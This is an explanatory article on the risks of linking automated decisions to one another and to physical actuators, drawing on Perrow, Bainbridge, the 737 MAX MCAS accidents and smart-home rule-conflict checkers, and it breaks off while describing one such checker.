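# Decisioning networks: the risks of connecting automated decisions to one another and to physical actuators

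## Automated decisions, the links between them and the hardware they drive

An automated decision is one in which software chooses among actions without a person approving that particular choice. The software can be a fixed rule ("open the valve below 20 °C"), a trained model, or a language-model agent, meaning a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Early industrial control equipment made such choices in isolation, using specialised hardware and proprietary protocols, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ordinary internet technology is now replacing that older technology, and much of the isolation is disappearing. A decisioning network is a set of automated decisions in which the outputs of some decisions change the inputs or effects of others.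 When such a network also drives motors, valves, locks or heaters, problems in the links between decisions can have physical results, such as a cold hospital ward, a door that will not open or a generator that shuts down.

"Decisioning" is a business software term. FICO, the American company behind a widely used credit score, has a glossary entry, *decision*, that defines the term as the automated selection of an action by business rules, such as whether to raise a customer's credit line and by how much. FICO's documentation also uses the phrase "automated decisioning systems". "Decisioning network" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Engineers who work on the same problems use the terms control systems, cyber-physical systems or systems of systems.

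### The control cycle

Sensors and actuators connect software to the physical world. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or flow, and turns it into a signal. An actuator turns a signal into a physical effect; motors, valves, heaters, relays and brakes are all actuators. According to NIST's glossary, an actuator runs on its own source of energy, typically electric current or hydraulic or pneumatic pressure, which is why a weak signal can move a heavy gate. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors or actuators that exchange data over a network. Under NIST's *IoT Definitions* (2023), a device needs only one sensor or actuator and one network interface to qualify, and a 2020 US statute uses the same definition.

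A controller works in a cycle. A sensor measures the process. The controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the process should hold, and calculates a command. An actuator carries out the command. The sensor then measures the changed process, and the cycle repeats.

That return to the sensor makes the arrangement a closed loop, because each new measurement reflects the effect of the previous action. A feedback loop is the path by which a decision's effect returns to it as an input. A timer that runs the heating from six to nine, whatever the temperature, is an open loop because it receives no feedback. Industrial loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. Many monitoring systems have no automatic path from sensor to actuator. The readings go to a screen, and a guard or an engineer decides what to do.

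### One building in four stages

A hypothetical office building shows how links accumulate. At first, each floor has its own separate thermostat, which closes a relay to turn the heating on below 20 °C and opens it to turn the heating off above 21 °C. The thermostat affects only the air on its floor, and only that air and the people who turn its dial affect the thermostat. The relay may stick, or somebody may put a coffee machine under the sensor, but an engineer who understands the rule, the sensor and the relay can find the fault. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) observes that simple controllers of this sort ran for a long time without unexpected behaviour; the surprises came with controllers that adjusted their own parameters during operation.

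The owner then buys an energy manager, a program that keeps the building's electricity demand under a ceiling and shifts consumption to cheap hours. Each thermostat now reports its heating demand to the energy manager, which sends back a set point of 22 °C for the hour before the evening price peak and 19 °C during it. The thermostat still switches the heating on and off by comparing a temperature with a threshold, but the energy manager's decision now sets the threshold. NIST describes the same arrangement in industrial plants, where control loops are nested and one loop supplies the set point for another. This arrangement allows a fault that a lone thermostat could not have. If a technician lengthens the thermostats' reporting interval from one minute to fifteen to save battery, every thermostat still heats its floor correctly, but the energy manager plans with outdated figures and the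 building overshoots its ceiling.

Over the following years the owner adds ventilation, lighting, motorised blinds, badge-operated doors and fire detection, each from a different supplier. NIST estimates that operational equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so one plant room can hold several generations of controllers. Each supplier tests its own product against its own specification, and nobody has a specification for the combined system. *Safety and Security for Intelligent Infrastructure*, a white paper on smart public works (Fu, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), uses the heating and ventilation system and the lighting system of a single building as its example of growing interdependence, in which a failure in one component can spread to others that rely on it.

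Finally, the suppliers move their control software into cloud services, which run in remote data centres and reach the building over the internet. The sensors and relays stay where they were, but the software that controls the relays may be hundreds of kilometres away. NIST describes a common three-tier layout, with devices at the edge, business applications at the top, and a platform between them, often in the cloud, that processes commands and forwards them to the devices. Even opening the front door may require a credential check by a server outside the building. The service that sets this building's temperatures may use the same code to set those of thousands of others.

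In *Trusted and Trustworthy AI*, an essay from December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied this picture to the whole internet. A robot is classically defined as something that senses, thinks and acts. Schneier argued that the internet had come to do all three, with cameras and thermostats as its sensors, drones and cars as its actuators, and software in between. Together these form a robot whose sensors and actuators are scattered through the environment and whose processing happens elsewhere. His first example is an AI-driven thermostat that negotiates with the power company over when to run heavy appliances or charge the car. His larger examples are a vast network of power generation and consumption in which each building is a node, and driverless cars that a central system controls so that they brake together.

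These were forecasts, and Schneier expected the larger changes to take time. The image also suggests more unity than most real networks have. A factory robot usually has one maker and one task, while the products in the office building come from half a dozen suppliers and have only their owner in common.

### Four kinds of link

Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one component affects another. Components in the building are coupled in four ways, some much easier to find than others.

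A direct handoff passes the output of one decision to another as input, by design. The set point that the energy manager sends to a thermostat is a handoff. So is the traffic between a power station and the grid. NIST notes that the station's control system has to communicate with the wide-area system outside it to match production to demand. Handoffs appear in interface documents and contracts, so an engineer can list them.

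Shared data links decisions that use the same record, even if the systems making them send nothing to each other. Suppose the door system logs an estimate of how many people are on each floor, which its supplier intends for evacuation lists. A ventilation contractor finds the log and uses it to control the fans, without the door supplier's knowledge. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls such an unannounced user of the data an "undeclared consumer". (Technical debt is the extra work that quickly built software requires later.) The paper warns that undeclared consumers create "a hidden tight coupling" between the model and whatever depends on it, because any change to the model reaches systems its maintainers don't know about.

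Even correcting a signal can do harm. If the signal has long been wrong by a steady amount, the model that uses it will have adjusted to the error, and an unannounced fix upstream will make that model's results wrong. In the building, the ventilation contractor may have tuned the fans to a head count that was a fifth too high, so when the door supplier corrects the count, the meeting rooms get stuffy. Sculley and colleagues attribute the problem to engineers under deadline pressure, who use the most convenient signal when access is unrestricted. They drew on experience with prediction models at one company and did not count incidents, so their paper does not show how often this happens. But the problem requires only a readable output and a second team that uses it, and could arise as easily with a fixed rule as with a trained model.

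A physical channel is a property of the surroundings, such as temperature, light or grid voltage, through which one device affects another without sending it a message. For example, on a sunny afternoon a building's blind controller lowers the blinds to cut glare. The light sensors register a darker room, so the lighting controller turns up the lamps. The lamps give off heat, so the cooling system works harder. The three systems affect one another even though a network diagram of the building would show them as unconnected.

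Two software systems can influence each other through the world, which Sculley and colleagues call a hidden feedback loop. For example, one program may pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them. An improvement to either changes what visitors click, which changes the data the other receives. The systems can also belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict share prices, a bug in one firm's model can alter the other firm's trading.

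A shared supplier, model or service is even harder to see from inside any one building. Two office blocks at opposite ends of a city exchange no data and share no air, but if their thermostats run the same firmware, a faulty update can reach both on the same night. Fu and colleagues point out that infrastructure operators often deploy hundreds of thousands of devices with similar or identical hardware and software. Products from different makers share this risk if they use the same trained model or cloud service. A common source of failure matters most for backups, because a second thermostat gives little protection against the first one's defect if both came from the same production line with the same code.

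### What falls outside the subject

A decisioning network can go wrong while every component works as its maker intended. For example, two sound rules can give one device opposite commands. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents in general can arise from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. Many other failures of automated systems come from a single component and have nothing to do with links, as when a trained model misreads an image or a thermostat heats a floor to 30 °C because its sensor has drifted. Replacing the sensor fixes the thermostat.

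Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) go further. They review trading markets, online communities and other networks of people and machines, and argue that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the humans or the machines alone. That is probably too strong for the office building. Someone with every supplier's rules and a decent thermal model of the rooms could simulate a good part of what the systems do together, but usually nobody has all the rules in one place.

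A sequence of steps that one team designed as a single system is a different case again. When an employee holds a badge to the reader, the reader passes the credential to a door controller, a server checks it, and the controller releases the lock. A single specification covers all these steps, and a tester can run the whole sequence. The boundary is not sharp, because the sequence can become part of a network without anyone changing it, for example when the ventilation contractor starts to read the door log.

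An ordinary network failure, such as a cut cable or an overloaded router, stops messages from arriving. That is a communications problem in itself, but it is relevant here because of what the devices do when commands stop coming, such as whether the heater stays on and the lock stays shut. A network that works perfectly will still deliver a harmful command promptly, and the blinds and the lamps affect each other even without a network.

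### Why people connect decisions

Owners put up with all this because the links benefit them. Fu and colleagues use the example of networked electricity meters, which save the utility the cost of reading meters, give it more precise information about outages, and let it predict and balance the load on its lines. Households with solar panels can also sell power back. Fu and colleagues judge these gains large enough to justify the expense of meters that should last 20 to 30 years, and they expect further savings as new methods are used to analyze the data.

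Speed is another reason. NIST observes that some processes need faster or more regular responses than a person can reliably give, and a person who has to copy a figure from one screen to another delays every step that follows. Isolated devices also cannot coordinate, however fast they are. A power station cannot adjust to demand it cannot measure, and Schneier's cars can brake in step only if they all receive a common signal.

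How much connection these gains require is debatable. Dulac and colleagues accept that designers choose complex, tightly connected designs because such designs often do more, and more efficiently. But they maintain that simpler designs with fewer and weaker links can usually achieve the same basic goals. If they are right, many of the links in a building like this one are there by choice, and the owner could remove some of them with only a modest loss of function or efficiency.

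### Perrow's two axes

The number of links in a system is a poor measure of its danger. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and instead classifies systems on two scales, from loose to tight coupling and from linear to complex interaction.

His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the features of each. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay, and people can reorder the steps or find substitutes. Interaction is linear when parts are physically separate, each control has a single purpose, and operators get direct information about what is happening. It is complex when parts are close together or share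 connections, controls interact, there are many feedback loops, and operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect signs. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is more efficient but also more complex, because trouble in either stage can now affect the other.

Four familiar systems occupy the four corners:

| | Linear interaction | Complex interaction |
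|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a failed part is easy to understand, but nobody can isolate it from the rest | Nuclear power plant: small failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread quickly |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end | University: much happens that nobody planned, but a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a bad decision can wait or be undone |

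Perrow's best-known claim, that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled will inevitably have accidents, is disputed, but the axes are useful without it. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, not measurement, and the axes are not wholly independent, since Dulac and colleagues hold that tight coupling itself produces complex interaction. The axes can also separate organisations within one field. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a short notice of the book on a US government patient-safety site, counts many health-care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled, because a hospital process, once begun, often has to finish within a set time.

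A system's position on the chart can change. Perrow writes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. According to Dulac and colleagues, controllers now divide the sky into sectors, limit and control the handoffs between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

The office building has moved in the other direction. When it had only standalone thermostats, it was loosely coupled and linear, close to the assembly line. The blinds, lamps and cooling added proximity, interacting controls and feedback loops, and the cloud services added common connections. Perrow lists all four as features of complex interaction. The building's coupling differs from link to link. Concrete floors hold heat for hours, so there is plenty of time for someone to report and fix a wrong set point from the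 energy manager, but there are only seconds to correct a wrong command to a door lock during a fire.

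## What changes when a decision moves hardware

### Wrong records and wrong movements

When a software bug puts a wrong entry in a building's door log, somebody can correct it the next morning, but a wrong command to the lock can have consequences that nobody can reverse. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) lists failures of both kinds. Traffic cameras in New Orleans issued speeding tickets to parked cars, but a city can cancel a ticket and refund the fine. At a car plant, a robot grabbed a worker instead of a part and crushed him to death against a metal plate.

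Many movements are reversible, such as lowering a blind. But while people can usually restore an earlier version of a record, they often can't undo a physical process. If a cold store warms up overnight, cooling the vaccines again doesn't make them usable.

Movement also releases energy. The possible damage depends on the actuator's power source and on whatever the actuator holds back, such as water behind a gate. It depends little on how complex the software is. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of robotic welding equipment, which has a simple control system but several layers of protection because of the harm it could do.

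Decisions that move hardware also tend to leave less time for review. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day while somebody looks at it, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, whether or not anyone has checked the last steering command. Switching the machine off may not help either. A faulty billing program can be stopped with little risk, while an aircraft has to keep flying and a reactor may still need its cooling pumps. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state, which is the condition the machine should enter when its commands or sensors are no longer reliable.

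The people at risk may have had no say. Williams and Yampolskiy sort victims into four groups: operators, other staff and users, unrelated bystanders, and future generations. Bystanders and future generations cannot avoid the hazard and may not know it exists.

None of these differences strictly depends on a motor. If a hospital database wrongly shows that a patient has had the evening dose of an epilepsy drug, the nurse may withhold it and the patient may have a seizure. That harm is physical and may be permanent, even though no machine moved or released energy. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a man whom police wrongly arrested after Apple's systems misidentified him as a shop thief. Conversely, a motor command can have trivial effects, as when the blind stops ten centimetres too low.

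The more useful distinction is how directly a decision leads to a physical effect, and whether anything along the way can stop it. In the hospital, the nurse can ask the patient about the evening dose. If the hospital then buys a dispensing cabinet that reads the database and keeps its drawer locked, that check disappears, and the same database error now controls a lock.

### The Williams and Yampolskiy schema

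Williams and Yampolskiy designed their 2021 schema to assess an AI system and its surroundings before anything goes wrong. The assessor first chooses a target, meaning something that the software's output affects. In their example of a chemical plant, the target could be the software signal inside the computer, the controller's electrical output, a valve's movement, the flow rate through the valve, or a variable in the reaction downstream. They recommend repeating much of the assessment for targets at several scales, because analyzing only one can miss consequences at the others.

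Four indicators describe whether a person could step in:

- Time delay is how long the output takes to have a significant effect on the target. An order of magnitude, such as seconds or hours, is enough.
- Observability runs from 0, for a complete black box, to 5, for a system whose relevant workings anyone can follow.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day that an operator spends monitoring the component when nothing seems wrong, or else the interval between checks.
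- Correctability also runs from 0 to 5. It is high if an operator can switch the AI off without disrupting the system, or if a backup can quickly take over.

The assessor then estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person controls the target. Perrow's two axes, coupling and complexity of interaction, together determine the risk of a system accident, which is an accident that arises from interactions the operators do not understand.

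A second rating combines a technology's energy level with its knowledge gap. Household appliances count as low energy, transport and mining as medium, and nuclear power and some chemical plants as high. The knowledge gap is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it, so it is large for a barely tested technique in mass production. The rating consists of a grade for the damage and a number from 1 to 4 for how far the victims may be from the system, where 1 means operators and 4 means future generations.

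Williams and Yampolskiy name the five targets in the chemical plant but do not score them. The scores in the following table are illustrative. They assume that a trained model controls a valve feeding an ingredient into a reactor, that the reaction gives off heat, and that the model opens the valve too far.

| Target | Time delay | Correctability | Maximum damage | Coupling and interaction: accident risk | Energy and knowledge gap: damage, victims |
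|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software signal | Milliseconds | 5 | None from the number alone | Medium, linear: low | Low, low: low, 2 |
| Electrical output | Milliseconds | 5 | Burnt-out valve motor | Medium, linear: low | Low, low: low, 2 |
| Valve position | Seconds | 4 | Burst pipe | Medium, moderate: medium | Medium, low: medium, 3 |
| Flow rate | Seconds to minutes | 3 | Overfilled vessel and spill | High, moderate: high | Medium, low: medium, 3 |
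| Reaction temperature | Minutes | 1 | Explosion that reaches the neighbours | High, complex: catastrophic | High, medium: high, 3 |

Every row results from the same wrong number. An assessor who traces its effects only as far as the software signal finds almost nothing to guard against. For the reaction temperature, however, the schema's rules call for conventional non-AI safeguards, human oversight, a simpler arrangement around the model, and an ethics committee, because people outside the plant could get hurt. They add a non-AI backup controller if the plant cannot run without the model.

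The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the harder it is to correct. An operator who watches only the reactor temperature learns of the mistake too late to correct it easily. Being able to see the valve position as well may give the operator several minutes' warning.

The table is less exact than it looks. Williams and Yampolskiy ask for coupling and complexity to be scored from 1 to 5, but their table has three levels for each, and they give no rule for converting scores into levels. They accept that the line between linear and complex interaction is subjective, because a process that baffles a novice can look simple to an experienced operator. Estimates of maximum damage vary even more. For a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, they imagine one assessor who trusts the backup cooling and predicts a lost day of production. Another assumes that the backup also fails and predicts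 the loss of the core. A third assumes that the containment fails as well and predicts that millions of people will be affected.

Their own trials had similar trouble. They estimated that a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, and later added a footnote about a similar machine that had caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. They also scored HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its control of life support scored "low" for potential damage because life support uses little energy, even though their estimate of the maximum damage included four lives. The energy scale misses harm that comes from withholding something, such as air or medicine.

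Scott and Yampolskiy had already conceded that some categories in their earlier scheme for classifying AI failures were unavoidably subjective. Williams and Yampolskiy report no test of whether two assessors would reach the same scores. Until someone runs one, the schema is more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement. Its most valuable step is probably choosing targets at several scales.

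### The time available to a person

The four indicators matter because they affect a simple comparison. A person can prevent the harm only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm*

where the time to act includes however long the hardware takes to respond.

In the reactor example, with invented figures, the valve opens too far when the temperature is 80 °C. The temperature then climbs by 2 °C a minute, and the vessel becomes dangerous at 110 °C, so the time to harm is 15 minutes. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, after 5 minutes. The operator needs 4 minutes to work out what is wrong and 1 minute to close the valve, and the reactor keeps heating for 3 minutes after that. The temperature therefore peaks at 106 °C after 13 minutes.

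Now suppose a more concentrated ingredient makes the temperature climb by 4 °C a minute. The time to harm drops to 7.5 minutes. The alarm sounds sooner, after 2.5 minutes, but the remaining steps, including the operator's decision, still take 8 minutes. The total is 10.5 minutes, which is 3 minutes too long. Even an alarm that sounded the instant the valve moved would be too late, because the remaining steps alone take longer than 7.5 minutes. Something other than a person has to close the valve, such as an interlock, a simple independent mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the controller commands.

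In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew similar lines between slow and fast failures. She considered manual shutdown workable if operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they think. With somewhat less time, operators may be able to hold the process steady for a while using well-rehearsed responses, but learning these takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

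### Why automation makes emergencies harder

Bainbridge mainly argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, including taking over in an emergency. The factors she identified affect every term on the left side of the inequality.

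People are slow to notice faults in machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The controller can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

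An operator who has not been controlling the process takes longer to understand it because they don't know its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in immediately after an alarm does not have that time.

Operators also get worse at acting, because physical skills deteriorate without use. In the studies she cited, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced operator again. If the process then oscillates, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the original fault or the operator's own clumsy corrections.

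Bainbridge did not argue for removing automation. She cited one set of experiments in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. She suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper is a short review, mostly of work on process plants and cockpits, and it gives no rate at which skill fades, so it can't be used to estimate the minutes in a calculation like the one for the reactor.

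*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures. It uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem worse.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of a safety assessment that relies on people to respond quickly. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found during design that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Part of its solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

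According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps fully retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved it again five seconds later. With a working sensor, this is an ordinary feedback loop in which the nose comes down, the reading falls, and MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it was. If the sensor reads 20° too high, lowering the nose may never bring the reading below the threshold, so the movement repeats.

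One crew had this fault and landed safely. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes a Lion Air flight from Denpasar to Jakarta in October 2018. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The problem came back when he reconnected it, so he disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

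After landing, the captain reported three warning messages but did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position when the engineers took over. Boeing's certified design included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but the installed software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. KNKT judged that the crew would most likely have reported this alert if it had appeared, and that the matching maintenance procedure would have revealed the faulty sensor.

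The same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, with its left sensor reading about 21° higher than its right. As the nose wheel lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall. Alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes followed. About two minutes later the flaps came fully up and the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps for a while. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes.

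The movements came roughly every 15 seconds, and for most of that time the captain countered them with the switches on his control wheel. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He told the captain he couldn't find it, and started reading it 46 seconds later. The instruction to use the cutout switches was in a different checklist, for a runaway stabiliser. The captain eventually asked the first officer to take over, but the first officer's corrections were too short to cancel the movements. Within a minute of the request, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. All 189 people on board died.

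The crew had about nine minutes between the first movement and that descent to find two switches, but they spent much of that time correcting the most recent movement, answering air traffic control and reading a checklist for a different problem.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right one. After two automatic nose-down movements, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew using them. But disconnecting the motor did not return the stabiliser to its earlier position, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric corrections, which suggests that the motor had been reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, the nose dropped, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people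 on board.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate wrongly. It classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it immediately. The company tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the pilots had no shaking column and no alerts about speed or altitude. In the terms of the Williams and Yampolskiy schema, Boeing had assessed the target, the stabiliser, and left out the other systems that used the same sensor reading. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots.

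MCAS was one of several causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, a summary for Cranfield University, notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. The NTSB stressed that its own report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Bainbridge's warning that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators fits these accidents better than her account of sudden handovers from automation. The pilots were already flying by hand when MCAS activated, but one wrong reading had set off alerts in several systems at once. The NTSB found that neither crew had the tools to identify the most effective response. It recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly should account for every alert that could accompany the failure.

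## Conflicts between rules that each work correctly alone

Both 737 MAX accidents began with a faulty sensor reading, but automated decisions can also conflict when nothing is broken. Telephone engineers encountered this problem long before smart homes existed. They called it feature interaction, meaning that features that work correctly alone misbehave when they run together. For example, call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, while forwarding on busy sends the second call to another number. If a subscriber has both features, the exchange cannot keep the second caller on the line and also forward the call, and neither feature's specification defines which should take priority.

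A telephone company can at least list the features it sells, test them in pairs and choose which takes priority. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) deals with cases where nobody has such a list. It defines an algorithmic collision as a harmful interaction between systems that operate without information about each other, or whose deployers do not know what else is running in the same surroundings. The paper illustrates this with a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate. The host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained the two customs to them. The first technical example is a pair of driverless cars from different makers that approach each other head-on. If one veers to its left and the other to its right, they collide.

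Engineers who look for feature interactions have all the parts and need to find the bad combinations. A collision adds a new difficulty, because someone must first discover that the other system exists. Chiodo and Müller describe their work as an early concept paper, and it offers examples, not measurements. They also use the term "collision" loosely, since one of their cases is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses came entirely from its own software.

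A smart home falls between the telephone exchange and the two cars. The household owns all the devices and could list its rules, but the suppliers can't, because nobody knows in advance which apps and devices people will install together (Bagheri, 2022).

### Four patterns in one home

Most home automation platforms let people write trigger-action rules. A trigger is an event, such as a temperature passing a threshold. An action is a command to a device or service. Many platforms also allow a condition, which has to be true before the action can go ahead. These pairs of rules could all belong to one household:

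| Pattern | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory commands | When the hall sensor detects motion, unlock the front door | At 11 pm, lock the front door |
| Unintended chain | At 5 pm, turn on the heater | When the room gets warmer than 26 °C, open the window |
| Loop | When a new appointment appears in my calendar, phone me | When I miss a call, add an appointment to my calendar |
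| Disabled condition | At 9.55 am, turn off the home Wi-Fi | At 10 am, arm the burglar alarm unless my phone is on the home Wi-Fi |

The heater pair adapts an example from *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control* (Ding and Hu, 2018). The others simplify examples from *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019).

Both door rules pass a test in which someone walks through the hall at noon and sees the door unlock, then checks at 11 pm that it has locked. But if someone walks through the hall at exactly 11 pm, the platform has to carry out two opposite commands, and the later one determines whether the door stays locked. The order may depend on small delays, so even a test of both rules together can pass one night and fail the next.

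When the rules are tested separately, the heater rule passes if the heater comes on at five, and the window rule passes if the window opens when the tester warms the sensor by hand. Comparing the text of the two rules doesn't reveal the conflict either, since one names a heater and the other a temperature. The rules interact because the heater warms the room. If the residents are out, the heater may eventually cause the window to open with nobody home. A joint test would reveal this only if it ran long enough for the room to warm up.

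The calendar loop starts when the resident misses one automatic call. The missed call creates an appointment, the appointment causes another call, and the cycle repeats until someone answers or switches off a rule. A tester who answers the phone during a joint test will not see the loop. Loops can also run through the surroundings. For example, a heater warms a room until a window opens, the cold air turns the heater back on, and the temperature oscillates.

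In the alarm example, the alarm rule uses the phone's connection to the home Wi-Fi to infer whether the resident is home. The other rule turns the Wi-Fi off five minutes before this check, so the alarm rule arms the alarm while the resident is still in the kitchen. Each rule does what its text describes, and a tester who checks the alarm rule with the Wi-Fi on will find that it works.

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives a version that is harder to spot. One rule turns off a living-room plug at night to save energy. Another turns on a security camera when everyone is away. If the camera gets its power from that plug, the energy rule disables the camera. Neither rule mentions the connection, so someone would have to check what is plugged in to find the conflict.

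Testing every pair is already a lot of work. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 rules make 190 pairs, and some conflicts need three rules or devices. In a house that Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, studied, the air conditioner, washing machine and dryer together made enough noise to trigger rules that were waiting for a sound. Sound levels in decibels combine as

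*L* = 10 log₁₀(10^(*L*₁/10) + 10^(*L*₂/10) + 10^(*L*₃/10))

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three machines in this house produces 60 dB at a sensor whose threshold is 64 dB. One machine does not trigger the sensor, and two together produce only 63.0 dB. All three produce 64.8 dB, and the rule runs. Tests of every machine alone and every pair of machines would all pass.

### How a checker searches for conflicts

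Researchers have built programs that look for such conflicts before the rules go live. A checker first splits each rule into its trigger, condition and action. It then adds a model of what each action changes, including physical effects such as a heater raising the temperature, and which sensor measures each change. Someone has to specify which outcomes must never happen. The checker then searches for a sequence of events that leads to one of them.

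For the heater and the window, the forbidden state could be "window open and nobody home". The search might find this path:

1. The heater is off, the room is at 20 °C, the window is closed and nobody is home.
2. The clock reaches 5 pm, and the heater turns on.
3. Time advances, and the model raises the temperature to 27 °C.
4. The window rule runs, and the window opens with nobody home.

The checker reports the path as well as the conflict, so the user can see which rules to change.

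This technique is called model checking. Ideally, the program examines every possible state, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of devices. Fourteen devices that are each either on or off have 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations, even before counting temperatures and times. Wang and colleagues reduced the work in their checker, iRuler, by moving the clock and the temperature only to values that appear in the rules. If two rules use timers at 8 am and 9 am, the model skips the minutes between them. They also limited the number of steps in a search, to 15 in the example they print, so that search would miss a conflict that takes 16 steps.

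Real temperatures and start times vary continuously, so the number of states is infinite, and no general procedure can settle every such case. Ozmen and colleagues first tried a grid of start times, in which each app in their model could start at any ten-minute mark within an hour. That gives seven possible start times per app and 2,401 combinations for four apps. They then used falsification, a guided search for a counterexample. Each simulated run gets a score, called the margin, for how close it came to breaking a policy. If a window opens at 26 °C and the simulated room peaks at 24 °C, the margin is +2. If a run with both the heater and the oven on peaks at 26.5 °C, the margin is −0.5, and the checker has found a violation. After each run, the checker picks new start times that should make the margin smaller.

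Falsification took an average of 21 seconds to check one policy on four interacting apps. It stops after at most 100 runs, so failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. In the experiments, the slower grid found the same conflicts as falsification.

### From program code to a real house

The three studies so far differ most in how close they came to a working home. Ding and Hu worked from the code of 185 official apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, and extracted usable trigger-action rules from 135. Their program, IoTMon, also analysed the words in each app's description to identify the physical properties the app involved. Across the apps, it found seven such properties, including temperature, motion and smoke, and four shared software states, such as the time and whether a lock was open.

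Ding and Hu matched one app's action with another's trigger and obtained 162 distinct chains. They scored each chain by how much it differed from the behaviour of single official apps, assuming that unusual behaviour was riskier. The program flagged 48 chains, and they judged 37 of these risky after inspecting the list by hand.

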